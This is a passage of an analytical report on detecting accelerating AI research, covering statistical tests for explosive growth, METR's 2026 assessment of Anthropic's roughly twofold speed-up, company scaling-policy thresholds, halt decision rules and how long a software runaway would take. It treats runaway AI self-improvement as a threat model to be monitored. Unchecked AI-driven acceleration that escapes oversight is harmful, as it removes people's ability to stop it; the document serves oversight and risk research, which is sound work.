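The test fits the equation to many stretches of data that all end in the current month but start at different times. For each stretch, it measures how far δ is above zero relative to its uncertainty, and it keeps the largest result. Simulated prices without a bubble show how large that result could be by chance. Trying many starting dates prevents an old, burst bubble from hiding a new one. The test can serve as a warning system if it is repeated every month.

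In principle, the test could distinguish a single step up in the pace of AI progress from an explosion, which Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves could not. But it would not work well on the public index, for three reasons.

The ECI series is too short for the test to detect a new explosion quickly. The economists' usual rule sets the shortest stretch of data the test can use at a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the record, where T is the number of readings. They applied the test to about 1,700 months of US share prices, for which the shortest stretch is about 5% of the record. For the ECI's 17 record-setting models it is about 45%, or eight models, which took nearly two years to appear. Soon after an explosion began, most of the data in that stretch would therefore predate it.

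The result also depends on the scale. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially for years, and steady exponential growth is explosive by this definition, so a test on the number of hours could raise an alarm even if progress were ordinary. The ECI is a better choice because ordinary progress on it is close to a straight line. Its arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the result, since *a* absorbs it, but using a different S-curve in the index could curve the line enough to change the result.

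A single increase in pace can also look like explosive growth. After a one-time doubling of pace, the index is both higher and rising faster than before, so the estimate of δ is likely to be positive. The 2024 break might therefore have produced a positive result, even though better training methods seem to explain it. The test would be more useful on companies' internal daily or weekly records, such as experiments per researcher, because a few months could provide a hundred readings. Users would still need to choose a scale on which normal growth is a straight line.

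### The data that would shorten the delay most

Evaluators first need to know whether most of the noise comes from measurement error or uneven progress, because by Lorden's formula the delay in detecting a doubling of pace is 4 months in one case and 23 in the other. They could find out fairly easily by testing the same models several times on fresh sets of tasks. The spread between repeated scores is measurement error, and the remaining scatter around the trend comes from uneven progress.

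If measurement error dominates, the best remedy is regular testing of unreleased models. Each company could run its best internal model through the same private set of difficult tasks every month, whether or not it planned a release. Taking a reading every month instead of every three months would cut the delay in the example from 6 months to 4, and halving the error would cut it to 3, though that takes about four times as many independent tasks. Monthly internal tests would also remove the wait between a company's first use of a model and its release, which these figures don't include.

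If progress itself is uneven, more precise tests won't help much, but combining several indicators would. Information from independent series adds up, so four series as informative as the index would cut the delay from 23 months to about 6, the same as halving the noise. The series would have to measure different things, so combining the ECI with METR's time horizon would add little because the two track each other so closely. Better candidates are agents' success rates on real research tasks, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and the time researchers spend on each project.

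A company can improve its baseline without waiting years for new data by running old models on new tests. If it has kept its models from the past three years, it could test all of them on the same tasks within weeks. It would then know its normal pace, and how much that pace varies, before taking its first new reading.

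## Whether a speed-up can be traced to AI: the 2026 study of Anthropic

A statistical test can show that the pace of AI progress has changed, but not why. More chips, more staff or one good training method would raise the same index. Separating these causes requires records that companies normally keep secret. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see many of its records, and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

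### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The study also included measurements from different phases of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

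METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could therefore place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones, which removes the gap between internal use and release.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. This is believable, because rivals could use a list of what improved fastest to decide what to work on,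 but outsiders would need the same information to check what caused the speed-up.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

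METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and adds Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the internal and public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

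| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range in the second row comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty varies, which can stretch the top of the scale, where the newest models are. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

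METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The true figure would be closer to 1.4 if the first explanation is right and closer to 1.9 if the second is.

The overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgement. It applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer or a language model can grade.

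Anthropic's confidential estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and judged this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). The difference between "just below 2" and "not yet by a factor of 2" matters because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of pace.

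The unreleased models also help show whether the speed-up lasted. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging only by public models, progress could have jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. The newer unreleased models do not fit that account. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report on one of its models. METR also considers a lasting change more plausible with these models included. Outsiders can see the unreleased models on METR's chart but cannot test them.

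### Working out the cause

METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. METR believes other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

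No experiment compared Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had no AI. Attributing the speed-up to AI therefore requires ruling out other causes and showing that AI's help is large enough to explain it.

**Compute.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is easy to check with company records by comparing compute growth before and after October 2025. But a company can also speed up by moving compute from safety research to capabilities research. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR reached a conclusion.

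One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. A rough calculation suggests that it can't be the whole explanation. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace through hiring alone would take about six times as many researchers as the old trend would have provided. A company that normally doubles its research staff every year would have had to multiply it by 12 instead. Raising the pace by 20% would take about 1.7 times as many researchers as the old trend, so hiring could plausibly account for the fifth of the speed-up that METR does not attribute to AI. This calculation is based on headcount, so it leaves out the effect of a few exceptional recruits.

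**Speed-ups on individual tasks.** Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This explains how AI could speed up research, but not by how much. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, estimates the size from Anthropic's report that staff were merging eight times as much code per person. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest version of the model is:

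labour uplift = growth in code ^ share of time spent coding = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The result hardly changes with σ, here the ease with which extra code can replace a researcher's other work:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If other work limits what code can achieve, researchers shift their time away from coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code. Anthropic could show which row best matches its situation by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

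If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a very rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the estimate falls to about 2. People may also write code they barely need because writing it has become so easy. But if the rest of the work became just 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree.

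A labour uplift of 2.5 is too small to explain most of a doubling. By the square-root rule, it makes research about 1.6 times as fast. If two-thirds of normal progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, total progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast, which is 40% of the increase in a doubling. But Kwa's code figure is from the second quarter, and METR's judgement concerns October. For AI to explain 80% of a doubling by then, labour uplift would need to have reached about 4.8. If AI helped only with coding, code per person would have to be 23 times its old level. If AI also made all other work twice as fast, 12 times would be enough. Anthropic could easily check whether code per person has reached these levels using its latest figures.

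**Bottlenecks.** Extra AI labour could not have sped up research much if the research were short of something AI can't supply. METR looked for such shortages, for example in compute and data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes an AI-driven speed-up possible but doesn't show that one happened, because extra staff or better methods would also have more effect without a bottleneck.

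The public can check very little of this argument:

| Step | What METR could use | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has roughly doubled | Scores of released and unreleased models | Scores of released models |
| Training compute did not grow faster | Company records | Only rough outside estimates |
| Hiring does not explain most of it | Headcount data and interviews | Rough staff numbers, which include people who do no research |
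| AI helps enough to explain most of it | Usage data, speed-up analyses and interviews | Anthropic's code figures and staff survey |
| Nothing obvious limits further gains | Internal measurements and forecasts | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the details |

Epoch AI's tests for acceleration use public scores, so they bear on the first row but not on the other four.

METR adds that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. Any feedback from AI to AI still runs mostly through people, who can slow it down.

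### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. She calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's conclusion is right.

In the earlier example with round numbers, doubling progress took a labour uplift of about 6. Two formulas show how that answer depends on its assumptions. With training compute growing no faster than before:

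algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (progress multiplier − 1) / s

Here, s is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 for the algorithmic speed-up because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

If experiment compute also keeps to its old trend, then:

labour uplift = algorithmic speed-up ^ (1/α), where α = 0.5

Here, α is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and a value of 0.5 squares the range to give 4 to 9. The table starts from a central case and changes one assumption at a time:

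| Assumption | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Central case: progress doubles, s = 2/3, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Progress is 3 times as fast | 4 | 16 |
| AI causes only 80% of the doubling | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Algorithms supply half of normal progress | 3 | 9 |
| Labour matters more than experiments (α = 0.7) | 2.5 | 3.7 |
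| Labour matters less than experiments (α = 0.3) | 2.5 | 21 |

METR would not be surprised by a speed-up in progress of 1.3 to 3, which therefore corresponds to a labour uplift of 2 to 16. If the right figure for progress is 1.4, the uplift needed is 2.6, very close to Kwa's estimate. So whether AI's known help with coding is enough to explain the speed-up depends largely on the disputed choice of which models to include in the index.

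The square also assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ between the two were 0.5, extra labour could never more than double the pace of research, so it could not produce the 2.5-fold gain. With the manufacturing estimate of about 0.7, the gain would require 11 times the labour. If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, the gain is evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck.

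Cotra's last step goes from a labour uplift of 4–9 times at the start of the speed-up to perhaps 10 times now. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. If efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, three months at 2.5 times that pace raises it 4.2-fold instead of 1.8-fold. If r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, is 1.2, the labour uplift needed in the central case rises from 6 times to about 13 times after those three months and 26 times after six. If r is 3, it is only 11 times after six months.

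Cotra's figure of 10 therefore depends on how hard new ideas are to find and on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. On the assumptions above, an r of 1.2 is consistent with an uplift of 10 only if AI has sustained the doubling for about two months. If AI has sustained it for much longer, either ideas are easier to find than an r of 1.2 implies or AI's part in the speed-up is smaller.

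Cotra notes that the figure of 10 matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff surprisingly well. In October, staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Taken literally, that would make total progress about 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

However, the match is weak support. The reports came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a company survey for its sample size, question wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. Controlled trials have found nothing close to a twelvefold gain. In an update on its developer trials, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits,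 and neither result clearly differed from zero. But the trial missed some of the tasks best suited to AI, and the tools are now much better.

The polls and the calculation may also measure different things. Cotra's figure is for speed at everything, including thinking, but an employee who finishes a coding task in a twelfth of the time could truthfully report a 12-fold speed-up.

### Doubts about the size and the cause

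The comparison period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic adopted the training methods behind reasoning models later than OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist argues, part of its speed-up was a delayed version of the 2024 break. METR accepts that a slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the change. It also thinks other factors mattered at first, which is consistent with this explanation. A one-off gain should fade, but the newest internal models stayed on the faster trend. However, the record since October 2025 covers only a year, and scaling up a new method can take that long.

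Anthropic's benchmarks are also a source of doubt, because they are increasingly saturated and favour work with clear answers. METR says that the link between benchmark results and broader ability is uncertain, so the doubling might not extend to the parts of research that people still lead.

Mowshowitz replies that the public evidence includes only what METR had permission to share, and that METR implies the redacted evidence is stronger. The redacted evidence shaped METR's conclusions, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything might therefore narrow the disagreement without ending it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

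Wishful thinking is not a good explanation for the result, which was higher than the people reporting it had expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace this year. The data itself could still be biased, because Anthropic could decline individual requests.

### Evidence that could settle the cause

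A randomised trial of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose would be the most direct test. When a new model is ready for internal use, Anthropic could give it to half of its research teams a month before the others. It should measure the teams' results by how much compute their improvements save in training, not by lines of code or by how fast people feel they are working. Teams share their discoveries, so the trial would probably understate the benefit to the whole company. It would still show whether better AI leads to better algorithms, which the published evidence does not settle.

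Anthropic could also publish quarterly figures for its research staff, experiment compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each as a multiple of its 2024 level. These multiples would reveal much less than the underlying figures or a description of the methods. Outsiders could use them to repeat most of METR's comparison and replace the guesses in Cotra's calculation. Publishing the split of compute between safety and capabilities would fill the gap left by the abandoned check.

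Data from other companies would help separate AI's contribution from causes specific to Anthropic. If AI is the cause, OpenAI's progress should also have sped up some months after its researchers began using much stronger agents, and companies with weaker tools should have gained less. If only Anthropic sped up, hiring or a better training method would become more likely explanations.

Where trade secrets prevent publication, a second group could examine the unredacted evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Independent reviewers could estimate the speed-up and AI's share before seeing METR's estimates. If their estimates differed greatly from METR's despite using the same records, the 80% figure would deserve much less weight.

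## Which reading should trigger action, and what a false alarm costs

Anthropic has said it will respond to a doubling of pace, so METR's estimate has practical consequences. Other leading companies also have thresholds for automated AI research, but these differ in how much acceleration they allow, what they compare it with, and what the company must do once a threshold is crossed.

### What the companies have promised

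Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two alternative conditions. One is that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Overall capabilities are improving at least twice as fast as the baseline, or Anthropic expects them to.
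- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, and not from hiring or extra compute.
- If the trend continues, an even greater acceleration seems likely.

The new pace has to be double the pace Anthropic would have expected, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also recommends that any developer at this level be able to argue convincingly that spies, its own staff (including the chief executive) and the AI will not cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic won't commit to meeting that standard alone.

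The policy requires a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only as long as its lead. In the second, all competitors at that level have shown that they can contain the risk, and Anthropic has to match them. Leading companies are usually only months apart, so the first situation is unlikely to last. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

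Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, with the company stopping training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic employee's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old commitments were less binding than they looked because the company could always revise its policy.

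OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. "Critical" is fully automated AI research. One sign would be that, for several months, each new generation of models took a fifth as long to develop as in 2024. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

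Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has two levels. At the lower one, AI has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". At the higher one, AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. At both levels, the framework calls for tighter security and a safety review before large-scale internal use.

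### Davidson's warning signs

Tom Davidson proposed a much firmer rule in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). He considers AI very dangerous once it can make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. He therefore thinks a company should pause at either of two earlier signs unless it already has strong protections, including an outside body that approves major decisions and security that can withstand a hostile state.

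The first sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly caused by AI. Davidson chose such a long period to avoid reacting to a lucky streak. One year's progress in six months is enough if AI is very likely to be the cause. If the cause is unclear, the company should pause at least temporarily while it investigates.

The second sign, meant to guard against a sudden jump, is that AI passes a test showing it can do many research tasks alone, perhaps five out of ten. If the company doubts that such a model would speed up research, it should pause and give the model to a few employees in a randomised trial. If it decides to continue, it should review that decision every month for six months.

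| | Reading | Baseline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Total progress 2 times as fast | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Security, monitoring and outside review, with a delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Model generations take a fifth of the time | 2024 | Halt until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Substantially faster progress | Historical rates | Tighter security and a safety review |
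| Davidson | Software progress 2 times as fast | 2020–23 | Pause unless protections are in place |

Davidson's doubling is easier to reach than Anthropic's because it leaves out growth in training compute. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. If compute still triples, doubling the overall pace from 9-fold to 81-fold a year takes a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three normal years of software progress in one. In this example, Anthropic's threshold is the level that Davidson calls very dangerous, and his pause would already have begun.

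His protection against lucky streaks takes time, though. If Anthropic's software progress has been 2.5 times its normal pace since October 2025, as Cotra's central case implies, the company would complete three years' worth only around the end of 2026. One year's worth would have taken about five months, but at that stage AI was not clearly the cause.

### How Anthropic's threshold has worked in practice

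In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated. With a sample that small, even if all 16 people had said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to about one in six of all staff could have disagreed.

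METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that its argument didn't account for a possible large acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The August report had better evidence but a misleading summary. Its public version said research was not yet twice as fast, but the private estimate was only just below 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the public claim to investors. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July.

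Anthropic's later statements put it closer to the threshold. In its late-September report on Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, as Mowshowitz notes. In its early-November share prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the prospectus, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

Part of the disagreement is about how sure Anthropic has to be. The policy requires only that AI's role be *plausible*, but it doesn't say how confident Anthropic must be in the doubling itself. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Someone who goes by the central estimate would say Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, while someone who wants to act on a one-in-ten chance would have acted long ago.

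Anthropic has also kept changing the wording. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It revised the threshold in April, after its readers found the language unclear, and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. The company admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

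The July revision settled a hard case, in which a slowdown in the supply of chips would halve progress on its own, but AI's help keeps the overall pace constant. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. This rule describes the trend reasonably, but it could hide a strong feedback loop. If the supply of chips recovered, the pace could double with little warning.

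In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to reword a threshold whenever they cross it in a way that seems harmless. He would like them to honour the original anyway, since a commitment is meant to hold when people under pressure can think of reasons to ignore it. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But he thinks changing a rule should be much harder when a company is about to break it.

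### When halting is worth the cost

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a runaway has begun. If a company halts and there is no runaway, it pays a cost *C* for nothing. If it carries on and there is one, the outcome is worse than if it had halted, by an amount *L*. The expected cost of a mistaken halt is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of mistakenly carrying on is p × L. Halting is therefore better when:

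p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt of several months costs $20 billion and that a runaway would do $200 billion of damage, all of which the halt would prevent. Then C is 20 and L is 200 − 20, or 180, so the company should halt if the probability of a runaway is above 10%. At a probability of 21%, the expected cost is about $16 billion for halting (0.79 × 20) and about $38 billion for carrying on (0.21 × 180).

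If the halt would prevent only half of the damage, L falls to 100 − 20 = 80, and the threshold rises to 20%. An unreliable halt therefore needs stronger evidence than a reliable one.

People who fear human extinction would find a damage estimate of $200 billion absurdly low. With damage of $20 trillion and a fully effective halt, the threshold would be 0.1%, and almost any evidence would justify stopping. But a needless halt can also do far more harm than lost sales. It could let a more reckless developer take the lead, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a complete stop. It would also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm. The rule depends only on how bad missing a runaway is relative to a needless halt, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either outcome. Someone who thinks missing a runaway is 99 times as bad should act at a probability of 1%, or at 20% if they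 think it is four times as bad.

A company has a reason to set the threshold too high, because it pays most of the cost of a halt while everyone shares the damage from a runaway. In the example with $200 billion of damage, if the company would suffer only a tenth of that, it would lose $20 billion in a runaway, the same as it would lose by halting, so it would gain nothing by halting even if it were certain that a runaway had begun. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company set the threshold.

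### How much one alarm tells you

Even a sensitive test can produce mostly false alarms if runaways are rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a runaway has begun, and the test catches 90% of runaways but has a false-alarm rate of 38%, the average in Ho and colleagues' simulations. In 1,000 such situations, the test would produce 90 real alarms and 342 false ones, so only about 21% of alarms would be real.

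| Evidence | Probability of a runaway | Share of runaways missed |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, 38% false-alarm rate | 21% | 10% |
| One alarm, 14% false-alarm rate | 42% | 10% |
| Two independent alarms, 38% each | 38% | 19% |
| Two independent alarms, 14% each | 82% | 19% |

The lowest false-alarm rate in the same simulations is 14%. Cutting the rate to that level is slightly better than adding a second independent indicator, and it doesn't cause the user to miss more runaways. If the first test raises no alarm, the probability of a runaway falls from 10% to about 2%.

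These figures overstate the test's reliability, because they assume that it never mistakes an ordinary acceleration for a runaway. The 2024 break was probably a real acceleration caused by better training methods. If another 20% of situations involve one-off gains like that, and 90% of them also trigger the alarm, the chance that an alarm means a runaway falls from 21% to 17%.

The starting probability matters as much as the test, and it depends on the period it covers. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a runaway over three years. Spread evenly, 15% over three years is only about 1.3% a quarter, and an alarm from a quarterly test with the same error rates would raise that to 3%. Someone who starts with a 50% chance over three years would begin each quarter at about 6% and reach 12% after an alarm. If the threshold for halting is 10%, only the person with the higher starting probability should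 halt, even though both agree about everything the test measured.

### Why two similar indicators count for less than two

Multiplying false-alarm rates is valid only if the indicators' errors are independent. Errors in the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are not, because both indicators depend heavily on coding tasks that a computer can check. If companies find a better way to train for such tasks, both indicators will rise, even if research in general is no faster.

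Suppose two indicators are so similar that when the first raises a false alarm, the second does too 80% of the time, instead of the 38% expected if they were independent. When the first catches a runaway, the second also catches it 95% of the time. Two alarms then mean a 24% chance of a runaway, barely more than the 21% after one alarm and much less than the 38% after two independent alarms.

Surveying staff does not necessarily solve this problem, because researchers who have seen a chart of rising scores may partly base their answers on it. A better second indicator, such as a randomised trial of AI tools, would have different weaknesses from the first.

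One of Anthropic's unreleased models shows how much two indicators can differ. Mowshowitz notes that the August report's "Model 2" scored only 1.5 points more than Claude Mythos 5 on the general index, AECI, which is about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, up from 50.3%. He suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal research and didn't give it many general skills. If so, an alarm based only on AECI would have missed much of what made the model useful for speeding up research.

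### One trigger or several steps

With a single trigger, a company carries on as normal until a reading crosses a threshold, and then stops. Outsiders can easily tell whether it has kept its promise to stop. But because so much depends on the threshold, the company has a strong incentive to dispute whether the reading is 1.97 or 2.

A graded response starts with cheap measures on weak evidence and adds expensive ones as the evidence gets stronger. The decision rule can set how probable a runaway must be to justify each step. The table continues the example in which a runaway does $200 billion of damage and a halt prevents half of it. Each threshold is the step's extra cost divided by the extra damage it prevents, both relative to the previous step, so the threshold for a halt is (20 − 4) / (100 − 40), or 27%.

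| Response | Total cost | Damage prevented in a runaway | Take this step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests and outside review | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Also delay internal use of new models | $4 billion | $40 billion | 13% |
| Halt research on more capable models | $20 billion | $100 billion | 27% |

After one alarm with a 38% false-alarm rate, the chance of a runaway would be 21%, which would justify the delay but not the halt. A second, independent alarm would justify the halt. If the company could only halt or do nothing, the threshold for a halt would be 20%, so it would have to halt after the first alarm. Less drastic steps such as the delay therefore prevent some needless halts and give people time to look for better evidence.

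A company with a graded response may end up doing whatever it prefers at the time. Anthropic's policy has something of this problem. Most of its planned measures are worth taking anyway, and the company's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether they are sufficient. The board and an independent trust have to approve a risk report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. Davidson's proposal is better in this respect because it specifies in advance what the company must measure, when it must pause and what would let it resume.

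It would probably be best for a company to publish a series of steps in advance, each with its own reading and required response. Anthropic's policy allows for this, suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding responses. The company would also need to say how confident it must be that it has reached each step. For example, if it acted at a 25% chance of a doubling, it would have to respond to METR's estimate of 1.9 without first settling whether the true figure was 2.

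### Evidence that would show where to set the threshold

Companies could measure the false-alarm rate by applying a proposed trigger to their past records. If a trigger would have gone off three times between 2021 and 2024, when AI did little of the research, it is too sensitive to justify a halt by itself. Evaluators could add simulated accelerations to the same records to see how many the trigger would detect.

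The losses from a halt are also easier to estimate than they were a year ago. Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, so it could report how much revenue it lost, how far rivals caught up and what safety work the delay made possible. A planned two-week halt by several companies together would provide similar data without an emergency. It would also show how much of the loss comes from falling behind rivals, because no participant would gain a lead over the others during it.

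The starting probability will be harder to agree on. Company data on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research would help, since a runaway is much less likely if the effect is small. People could also write down, before the next reading, how far a given result would change their estimate. If two experts agree on the probability of a runaway, but one would act at 1% and the other at 20%, they disagree about how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed runaway. More benchmark data won't resolve that, and governments are better placed than companies to decide whose losses should count.

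## Whether a warning would leave enough time to stop

A well-chosen threshold is no use if the runaway can no longer be stopped by the time anyone acts on the warning. The time available depends on β in the growth equation, which is the strength of the feedback minus the rate at which new ideas get harder to find.

### The time left in the growth equation

The equation gives software efficiency a growth rate, g, that rises as efficiency rises. It is easier to work with 1/g, the time efficiency takes to grow 2.7-fold at the current pace. If β stays constant, 1/g shrinks by β months every month. It reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after:

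time left = 1 / (β × g)

Suppose efficiency was growing sixfold a year and the pace has now doubled, to 36-fold a year (6 × 6). The natural logarithm of 36 is 3.58, so g is 3.58 a year and a 2.7-fold gain takes 12 / 3.58, or 3.35 months. At β = 0.5, that time shrinks by half a month every month and reaches zero after 6.7 months.

| β | Time left | Time until the pace is ten times today's | Efficiency gain by then |
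|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67 months | 60 months | 10²⁰-fold |
| 0.2 | 17 months | 15 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 6.7 months | 6.0 months | 100-fold |
| 1 | 3.3 months | 3.0 months | 10-fold |

Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, β is 0.05. Software would then have to become 10²⁰ times as efficient before the pace rose tenfold, and it would surely hit a physical limit first. With β at 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency would be enough. A weak runaway is therefore slower and also much more likely to hit a physical limit before the pace rises much.

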